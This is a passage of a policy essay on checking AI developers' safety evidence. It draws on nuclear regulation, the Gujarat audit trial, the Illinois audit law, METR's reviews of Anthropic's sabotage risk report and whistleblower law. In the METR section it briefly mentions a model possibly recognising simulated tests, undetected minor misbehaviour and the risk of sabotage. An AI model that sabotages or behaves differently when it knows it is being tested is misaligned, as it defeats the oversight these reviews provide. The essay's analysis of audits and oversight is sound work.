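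Evaluators can also become too sympathetic to the company because they eat in its canteen, depend on its staff for explanations, and may hope to work there one day. Political scientists call this regulatory capture. The NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI models change every few months, so a limit of a year or two would be more sensible for AI evaluators, along with a waiting period before they can join the company.

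Voluntary testing puts pressure on the testing body, because a company it embarrasses may withhold its next model. AISI published very unfavorable findings about Mythos 5 anyway, but a regulator should not have to rely on that kind of independence. A legal right of access to models would remove much of the pressure.

### Delay and the reform of the NRC

The ESBWR took nine years to certify. An AI regulator could not work at that pace, since Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in about three months. It could instead approve test methods in advance and quickly check each new model against them. The NRC did something similar when it approved PBLE, but that method contained errors. An AI regulator would therefore have to re-examine its approved methods regularly, especially when a new model produced an odd result.

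On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to move faster. It called for final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months. It also required the agency to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and create a faster route for designs that the Defense or Energy Department had tested. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would have only the minimum role required by law and would concentrate on new or unusual issues.

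Reviews have already become shorter. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled. They also scheduled 17 months to review an application to build the BWRX-300, a smaller reactor that GEH derived from the ESBWR. It is too early to tell whether faster reviews miss more errors. The 2025 inspection of GEH isn't evidence either way, because it began only ten days after the president signed the order.

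An 18-month limit would have required a decision on the ESBWR by February 2007, almost five years before NRC staff looked closely at the Quad Cities model. Even with a longer review, the staff approved the faulty method in March 2011, after more than five years, and lost confidence in it within months once they had the model's files and images. A short review that began with those files might have found the errors sooner than the long one did, if the NRC had enough specialists to examine them.

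## Checks made by private auditors

A regulator that cannot hire enough specialists could require AI developers to bring in outside auditors. Such auditors already check companies' financial accounts, food safety and pollution. The value of an audit depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, who receives the report, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. Usually the company chooses and pays, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. GEH's subcontractor LMS was even less independent, because it checked an acoustic model it had built itself.

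### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant originally hired its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

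Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They listed 633 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly chose half for a reformed system. After removing plants that turned out not to need audits, they had 473, with 233 in the reformed system and 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

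1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

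Even if engineers repeat only one reading in five, they will probably re-measure at least one result from an auditor who invents many. If each visit has a 20 percent chance of a repeat and an auditor invents the results of ten visits, the chance that the engineers re-measure at least one is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-measured pollution at plants in the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors had put 73 percent of their readings just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

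The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, which left roughly 5 percent of readings false. Auditors in the reformed system also still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit, 39 percent compared with 14 percent in the engineers' readings.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, reports a 28 percent reduction in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system increased the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

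The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Plants probably cut pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit. This is discouraging for the Illinois AI law, which will require audits but sets a maximum fine of $3 million per violation. A developer could receive an honest and damning audit and find it cheaper to change nothing.

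The trial can't show which of the four parts made auditors report more honestly, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. But several audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better firms or making them richer. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. However, the bonus started on the same date for every plant in the reformed system, so something else that changed at that time might explain the rise.

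Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors could simply pocket higher pay if nobody checked their readings, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee was too low to cover real measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part might not get the 80 percent improvement. In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state, using software that assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

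### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state kept it in its final law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks. The auditor must also explain any material departures from these rules and assess the company's internal controls. The same section bans false and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance with that ban, an auditor would have to compare the developer's public claims with its test records, but a less thorough auditor might confirm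 only that the required documents existed and that employees had followed them.

The rules on independence deal with the most obvious conflicts. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and must have experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models. However, the developer chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again, so an auditor that reports problems could lose future work. The audit provisions do not limit how many consecutive years a developer may use the same auditor, or provide for anyone to repeat part of its work.

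Auditors will be entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents that the developer has published with redactions. But the developer can require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes.

State officials will see less than the auditor does. The developer receives the audit report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages even if officials ask for the report. Officials would find it hard to challenge a redaction without seeing the missing text. In Gujarat, the auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant.

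### Proposals for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding system, in which auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and many of his coauthors work at universities, think tanks and organizations that test AI models.

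The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, which the paper equates with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. By this account, a private audit today could catch many honest errors and some careless work but could not reliably detect the kind of concealment the Justice Department alleged against GEH.

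Brundage and colleagues would also require waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They called for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their auditors. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

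Some of the authors' employers could earn money from a larger audit market, which is a reason for caution about the proposal. But an oversight body would also constrain those employers.

An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged companies to volunteer for certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them.

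| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The plant and the regulator | The regulator could withdraw certificates, but its review was mostly a formality |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random assignment | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The plant and the regulator | Engineers repeat 20 percent of readings |
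| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The developer; redacted copies for the state and the public | No routine check |
| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, under standard terms | The developer for now, with alternatives to be explored | Directors and executives, sometimes regulators; a summary for the public | A nonprofit oversight body |

Illinois's system is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one, but that doesn't mean three in ten of its audits will be false. AI auditors may care more about their reputations than the firms that sold cheap pollution reports did, and journalists and researchers will read their published findings. But Duflo and colleagues noted that reputation had not kept reporting reliable without oversight even in very concentrated American audit markets, where it should matter most.

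### What outside reviewers have found

Some developers already let outsiders review their safety reports. In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, an unredacted report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic redacted five passages in the public version of the report. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that these passages had little influence on its conclusions and that the redactions were mostly reasonable.

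METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought parts of the argument were weak. Anthropic had relied on simulated scenarios without investigating in depth whether the model recognized them as tests. METR also knew of some less serious misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

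Some of the answers raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. Readers could not have learned either point from the report. The news made the model look slightly less dangerous, but also made METR slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

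Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had focused mainly on reinforcement learning as the source of bad goals, although they might also arise at other stages of training. The other was that the report did not state clearly enough which capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, so nobody could test the claim that Opus 4.6 lacked them.

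A second review found a counting error. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none thought so, but it had disclosed elsewhere that five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and four changed their answers. The fifth never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

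METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The procedure was still one-sided, like an engineer recalibrating only the sensors that showed high stress. That would probably lower the average even if the engineer did every recalibration honestly.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) described another, more basic fault in the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 employees could have answered "unlikely" while putting the chance at 40 percent, which is far from a very low risk.

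METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion without other evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model was automating research in any dangerous field. An auditor without its own test results would have found the conclusion much harder to judge. An auditor whose only task was to check that Anthropic had followed its procedures might never have asked whether a survey of 16 people was good enough.

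METR published both reviews after Anthropic had released the model, so they could not have influenced the release. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic read the reviews in advance, ask for the removal of sensitive information, and veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR made only one change, rewording a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR was allowed to tell people that it was conducting the reviews, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

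Anthropic has generally responded well to the criticism. After METR's first review of this kind, in 2025, Anthropic wrote that it largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern. But a company that volunteers for review is probably more cooperative than average, and a legal duty is needed mainly for companies that don't volunteer.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft relied on independent evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would not need a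 license, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Much of the anger was about what would happen after an evaluation. The government could block only a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

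An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted in law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for. Anthropic said a passage that would have overridden some state laws was not precise enough, and promised to rewrite it. Whether Illinois keeps its audits could depend on the new wording.

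Licensing auditors helps mainly when someone checks their work and is willing to remove the bad ones, so the lack of a license is probably not the draft's worst weakness. Gujarat certified its auditors and could withdraw their certificates, yet nearly three in ten readings were false. The Illinois law won't require a license either. The draft was stronger than that law in one respect, because it would have required evaluators to report any imminent danger they found, of the kinds listed in the bill, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

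### Scarce auditors, secrets and paperwork

Few people are qualified to audit frontier developers, and many of them work for such developers. MultiState estimated that the field had about a year and a half to build the needed expertise before the Illinois duty begins. Brundage and colleagues suggested that small organizations could form consortia, with one contributing security experts and another contributing model testers. Consortia would help, but they would not quickly produce a large pool of auditors.

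A small pool also makes conflicts of interest worse. If an auditor has only two large clients, losing one could cost it half its income. Paying auditors from a levy on all developers would reduce this pressure, and the cost should not be an obstacle. Even a $5 million audit would take only 0.01 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion a year. Random assignment is harder with so few audit firms, and each would need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for more than one year at a time when audits require this kind of learning.

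Developers can reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets, particularly if the auditing firm also works for a competitor. Reading rooms and bans on copying reduce the risk, and METR's reviews show that a developer can share unredacted material without the public report revealing much of it. But a confidentiality agreement can also keep an auditor from reporting something alarming. The law should let auditors report serious dangers and suspected false statements directly to the regulator, whatever their contracts say.

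Another objection is that audits will turn into paperwork checks. Brundage and colleagues share this worry, and want auditors to choose their own measures of safety instead of only confirming the company's. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so they want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If audits happened only once a year, an auditor could spend months on a model that the developer has already replaced.

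To keep audits from becoming a formality, government testers could follow the example of Gujarat's repeat measurements and rerun a random fifth of the tests in each audit, using their own tools. This would work for test scores but not for matters of judgment, such as whether a company's safety framework is strict enough, because those involve no measurement to repeat. If an auditor confirmed that a model could complete only 5 of 100 cyberattack tasks, and the government's testers got it to complete 6 of the 20 they reran, the regulator would have reason to question both the developer and the auditor.

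## Protecting and rewarding employees who report false safety evidence

An auditor who reruns a fifth of a developer's tests may still miss a result that the company has hidden, but the employee who ran the test already knows about it. To report it, the employee needs a channel, protection from retaliation and a reason to take the risk, and whoever receives the report must be able to check it. American law helps nuclear engineers with most of these requirements. It helps AI employees less and usually offers them no reward.

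### What happened to LeRay Dandy

Dandy joined GEH as a senior engineer in August 2008 and worked on structural evaluations of its steam dryers. According to *GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy Americas, LLC v. Dandy* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, 2014), he filed his sealed complaint on 10 January 2012, about a month after NRC staff had objected to GEH's benchmark model. He resigned almost a year later, on 4 January 2013, and went to work for Westinghouse, GEH's main competitor for dryer work.

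GEH sued Dandy that February, while the government's case against the company was still open. It accused him of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, conversion (wrongly taking property) and unfair trade practices. He had copied company documents and had them on a laptop and two thumb drives. The court recorded in a temporary restraining order, *GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy Americas, LLC v. Dandy* (2013), that he denied any wrongdoing and agreed to the order only to make his earlier assurances binding. They settled confidentially in March 2014. A month later, with Dandy's consent, the court permanently barred him from disclosing GEH's confidential documents or any information about how it analyzed steam dryers.

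GEH had a legitimate interest to protect, since an engineer with its files had moved to a competitor. But someone who alleges that an analysis is false will usually need documents to prove it, and a trade-secrets lawsuit is expensive to defend even if the company loses, so an engineer who heard about this case might decide not to report a false analysis.

Both orders exempted conversations with the United States government, so GEH could not use them to cut off the federal investigation. They did not exempt conversations with state or foreign regulators. This hardly mattered for a reactor, which is regulated federally, but it would matter much more for AI, because California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office enforce laws that an AI employer may have broken. Under the same terms, an employee could talk to CAISI but not to either of them.

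### Protection under nuclear law

The main protection for nuclear workers is section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Employee protection*. It prohibits employers from firing or otherwise penalizing an employee for reporting an alleged violation to the employer, refusing to take part in one, or helping with an official proceeding. The section covers companies that hold or seek NRC licenses, their contractors and subcontractors, and the NRC itself. A design certification is not strictly a license, but GEH also supplied licensed plants, so it would normally count as a contractor. LMS, which built GEH's acoustic model, could be covered as a subcontractor.

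An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Suppose an engineer objects in March to removing two sensors from a benchmark, and the company fires the engineer in June for missing deadlines. The engineer doesn't have to prove that the objection was the main reason. The company would need strong evidence, such as records showing that it had fired other people for similar delays.

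An employee who wins the case can get the job back, with back pay, legal costs and possibly compensation. The department is supposed to investigate within 30 days and issue an order within 90. If the department has made no final decision after a year, the employee can take the case to federal court.

These rules used to be weaker. Vera English, who worked at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, left contamination on a work table for days to draw attention to poor cleaning, and lost her job soon afterwards. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supported her, says the Labor Department rejected her complaint because she had missed the 30-day deadline. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1992 and made clear that the law also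 protects complaints made inside the company.

Section 211 also separates the safety question from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. If the Labor Department finds no retaliation, the NRC may not consider that finding when it decides whether the hazard exists. This second rule is sensible because an engineer who lost the job for some other reason can still be right about a dryer.

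NRC rules restrict secrecy agreements too. The rule for transporting radioactive material, as reproduced by FindLaw, prohibits any employment agreement or settlement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from giving the agency information about possible violations. A company therefore cannot require employees to keep such information from the NRC in order to receive severance pay.

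### Reporting a nuclear defect

A nuclear engineer can first raise a problem inside the company. Under 10 CFR Part 21, suppliers must evaluate possible defects and report to the NRC those that could create a substantial safety hazard. When NRC inspectors visited GEH in April 2012, its procedure allowed 60 days for the whole evaluation, including 14 days to decide whether a suspected problem was a real deviation from requirements. GEH told the employee who had raised the problem its decision, and the employee could object. Two evaluations were open again at the time of the visit because employees had objected.

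That right of objection is useful, but the company still does the evaluation. An engineering manager who was not a specialist in the dryer welds wrote the evaluation of them that the inspectors found inadequate. GEH did not specifically examine whether those welds could shed loose parts until NRC staff raised the issue in December 2011.

Some employees who had never filed a corrective action report told the inspectors that they would first discuss a problem with their supervisor and decide together what to do. That is probably the quickest way to get an ordinary mistake fixed, but it is a poor way to report a false figure that the supervisor ordered.

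An engineer can also go directly to the NRC, whose allegation program takes reports from workers and the public. Agency staff acknowledge a report, normally within 30 days, and a panel decides who should investigate it. The NRC tries to keep the person's identity confidential but does not promise this in every case. Because the agency employs engineers who review dryer analyses, it can send a technical allegation to someone who understands it.

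The NRC's inspector general runs a separate hotline for reporting fraud, misconduct and dangers to public safety, and does not try to identify callers. Between October 2013 and March 2014, the office received 103 allegations from all sources and opened 21 investigations. One completed investigation concerned the NRC's own staff, some of whom said managers had retaliated against them for raising concerns about flooding at nuclear plants in Tennessee. The inspector general did not substantiate retaliation, and four of the seven employees interviewed said they had not perceived any. Still, the case suggests that a regulator's own employees may also need a way to report concerns outside their management.

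### What Dandy's share was worth

In addition to these protections, Dandy could expect money. When the government joins a False Claims Act case, the relator normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery. In *US ex rel. Shea v. Verizon* (2012), the court described the 15 percent minimum as a finder's fee, due even to someone who does nothing except file the case. For the $2.7 million settlement, the range was

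0.15 × $2,700,000 = $405,000

0.25 × $2,700,000 = $675,000

The exact share depends mainly on how much the relator contributed, and the two sides can ask a judge to decide. For example, the relator in *United States of America ex rel. Robert Simmons v. Samsung Electronics America*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, asked for 22 percent of a $2.3 million settlement, or $506,000. The same percentage would have given Dandy $594,000.

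The U.S. Department of Justice said in January 2014 that Dandy's share had not been determined. The government also reserved the right to argue that the Act barred him from receiving anything, but settlements routinely include such wording, so it does not imply misconduct on his part. The final amount does not appear to be public.

Several hundred thousand dollars may not be enough. Ignoring conscience and other motives, reporting pays only if

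pR > qL

where p is the chance of a reward, R is its size, q is the chance that reporting will cost the employee the job, and L is the resulting financial loss. Suppose an engineer has a 30 percent chance of receiving $540,000, which is 20 percent of the GEH settlement. The expected reward is $162,000. If there is also a 50 percent chance of losing $400,000 in future earnings, the expected loss is $200,000, so the engineer would do better financially to stay silent. Taxes, and a lawyer who takes part of the award, would make the comparison worse.

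### The position of an AI employee

California's SB 53 contains the most specific American protection for AI workers. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. As in nuclear law, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the developer then needs clear and convincing evidence to defend itself.

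Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would normally include the person who ran the cyberattack test in the earlier example and saw the model complete 30 tasks when the company reported 5. It might not include an engineer on another team who came across the test log, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of law. Outside contractors are not covered employees, so a contractor who checks a model for a developer has weaker protection than a subcontractor's employee in the nuclear industry.

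Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and inform their directors and officers every quarter. The monthly update is a good idea because an employee who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is investigating the report or ignoring it. For reports outside the company, the law directs employees to the attorney general's office, which has no standing duty to test AI models. The office would have to find outside experts to assess a disputed test log.

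In the EU, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, and requires the employer to prove that any punishment was unrelated to the report. It does not require rewards for people who report. The AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025 and can follow up by demanding documents or access to the model. But the directive relies on the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer employed in San Francisco could use the tool but would have trouble using European law to get a job back.

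A federal law could cover more American workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, but the bill would not create a reward for reporting. Employers could not use an arbitration agreement to keep a case out of court. A developer that files a false report with a state agency may not be violating federal law, so an employee who exposed it might have to argue that the report hid a substantial and specific danger. Adding misleading safety evidence to the bill's list of protected disclosures would remove that doubt.

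| | Nuclear engineer | AI employee in California | AI employee in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees of license holders, applicants, contractors and subcontractors | Staff responsible for critical safety risks; other employees under general state law | Employees, contractors, applicants and former workers |
| Outside channel | NRC allegation program and inspector general | Attorney general or a federal authority | AI Office or national authorities |
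| Technical follow-up | NRC engineers | No dedicated testing staff | AI Office, with power to demand documents and model access |
| Reward | A share of the recovery if a false claim cost the federal government money | None under SB 53 | None under the directive |

### Company policies and exit agreements

Before these laws, AI employees depended largely on their employers' promises. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back vested shares and that the provision should not have been in its documents. The company then removed the provision and released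 most former employees from it.

Later that year, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline. Anthropic, which had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, promised in its 2024 safety policy that such terms would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise goes further than SB 53, which protects reports to officials and managers, not to newspapers. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and an employee about to accuse it of lying has little reason to rely on its goodwill.

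SB 53 now bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. An agreement like OpenAI's could still discourage people from reporting if they believed it applied to them. The NRC's wording is better on this point because it also prohibits terms that discourage a report.

### The missing reward

An employee who reveals that an AI developer sent California a false test result normally gets no reward if the developer received no federal money. The employee gets no share of the state's penalty, which can be up to $1 million.

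Even a 25 percent share of that penalty would be only $250,000. Suppose an AI researcher has a 50 percent chance of losing $3 million in pay and unvested shares, and a 30 percent chance of receiving a reward. The reward would have to exceed

(0.5 × $3,000,000) / 0.3 = $5,000,000

to cover the expected loss. California could not fund that from one penalty, whatever percentage it chose.

Securities law fills a small part of the gap. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. An employee of an AI developer could qualify if the false test result also misled investors. The program offers nothing to an employee who reports a result that is dangerous to the public but unimportant to investors.

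American car-safety law is a better precedent, because it rewards safety information even when no federal money is at stake. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported how the company handled engine defects. The award was 30 percent, the maximum share, of the $81 million in cash penalties that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had paid. Hyundai had fired Kim in 2016 and accused him of leaking trade secrets.

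### Whether rewards work

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, more than auditors or the SEC did. In health care, where the government is a major customer and whistleblowers can often sue on its behalf, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds. They revealed 14 percent in industries where they could not sue.

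That difference is large, but health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Billing fraud, for instance, leaves records that many employees can see. The study also found that, among employees who reported fraud and whose names became known, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties.

Later studies have tried to separate the effect of money from the differences between industries. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared federal courts that differed in how generously they treated relators. Where relators could expect more money, they filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If higher rewards had mainly attracted bad cases, that share should have fallen.

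Rewards also seem to deter fraud. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the SEC program made accounting fraud 12 to 22 percent less likely at the companies most affected. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Jetson Leder-Luis (2023) compared Medicare spending before and after several successful relator cases. The cases had produced about $1.9 billion in settlements, and Leder-Luis estimated that they saved roughly ten times as much by discouraging further fraud.

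All of this evidence is about money. An overbilled treatment has a price, and an accountant can often show that a company booked revenue it never received. But an employee who says a model should have had better tools in a cyberattack test is making a judgment that other experts may reject. Rewards would therefore probably work better for reports of hidden or altered results than for disputes over whether a test was good enough.

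Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees for *The Incentives Matrix* and found that a small payment could discourage people from reporting misconduct that strongly offended them. They would have reported it out of duty, but the payment made reporting look like a poor bargain. This is an argument for substantial rewards that are not presented as the main reason to report.

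### Objections to rewards

Companies worry about weak or self-interested reports, and some will certainly come from employees who misunderstood a test, want revenge or hope for money. The regulator can close most of the weak ones after a short technical review, as the NRC's inspector general presumably did with many of those 103 allegations. Motive matters less if the employee points to evidence that somebody else can check. A log that records 30 completed tasks is equally informative whether the employee who reports it is worried about the public or angry about a promotion.

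The danger to trade secrets is more serious, particularly if an employee copies model weights. Since 2016, federal law has protected people from trade-secret liability when they disclose secrets in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected violation of law. The law came too late for Dandy, and it does not mention foreign regulators or clearly rule out the other kinds of claim that GEH brought. Employees also rarely need to take much, and they should not need to copy model weights to show that a test score was false. If they report the test's name, its date and the identification numbers of its runs, the regulator has enough information to demand the records from the company.

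There is only weak evidence that rewards lead employees to bypass internal channels, so that a company learns about an honest error from its regulator instead of its own staff. According to the SEC's 2021 report on its program, more than 75 percent of the insiders who received awards had first raised the matter internally or understood that their superiors already knew. An AI law could encourage internal reporting by treating the date of an internal report as the date of the official one, so that an employee who went to a manager first would not lose the reward to a colleague who went straight to the regulator. The law should not require an internal report, because a manager who had ordered the deception would then have time to destroy the records.

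If the reward grows with the penalty, an employee might also delay reporting until the company repeats the false statement and incurs further penalties. The regulator should therefore reduce the reward for anyone who waited without a good reason.

### A scheme for AI safety evidence

A law based on the useful parts of these systems could work as follows.

Whistleblower protection should cover current and former employees, contractors, outside testers, auditors and the regulator's own evaluators, whatever their job titles. People outside the accused company sometimes have the best view of the problem. Deborah Cook, the whistleblower in a nuclear quality-assurance case that the U.S. Department of Justice settled with the supplier Energy & Process, had worked for the main contractor that bought from it. Protection should also cover someone who helped falsify a result on a manager's orders, though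 perhaps with a smaller reward. Section 211 similarly denies protection only to employees who deliberately cause a violation without their employer's direction.

**Protected subjects.** The law should cover reports about:

- false or altered test results
- runs left out of a report that would change its conclusion
- material differences between the tested model and the released one
- false figures for training compute
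- pressure on staff to change a safety finding

Employees who report safety evidence they reasonably believe is false should be protected, even if they turn out to be wrong. The protection should apply whether or not the model is above a compute threshold, since the employee may not know how much compute the model used and the company may have misreported it.

Employees should be able to report through an encrypted system that lets specialists ask them further questions while they remain anonymous. The specialists should also avoid exposing the employee by accident. If only three people knew about a test, a demand for its log would narrow the source to those three. The regulator could instead ask for the logs of every cyberattack test in the previous six months. No contract or court order should stop an employee from using the system, or from speaking to another government that regulates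 the same model.

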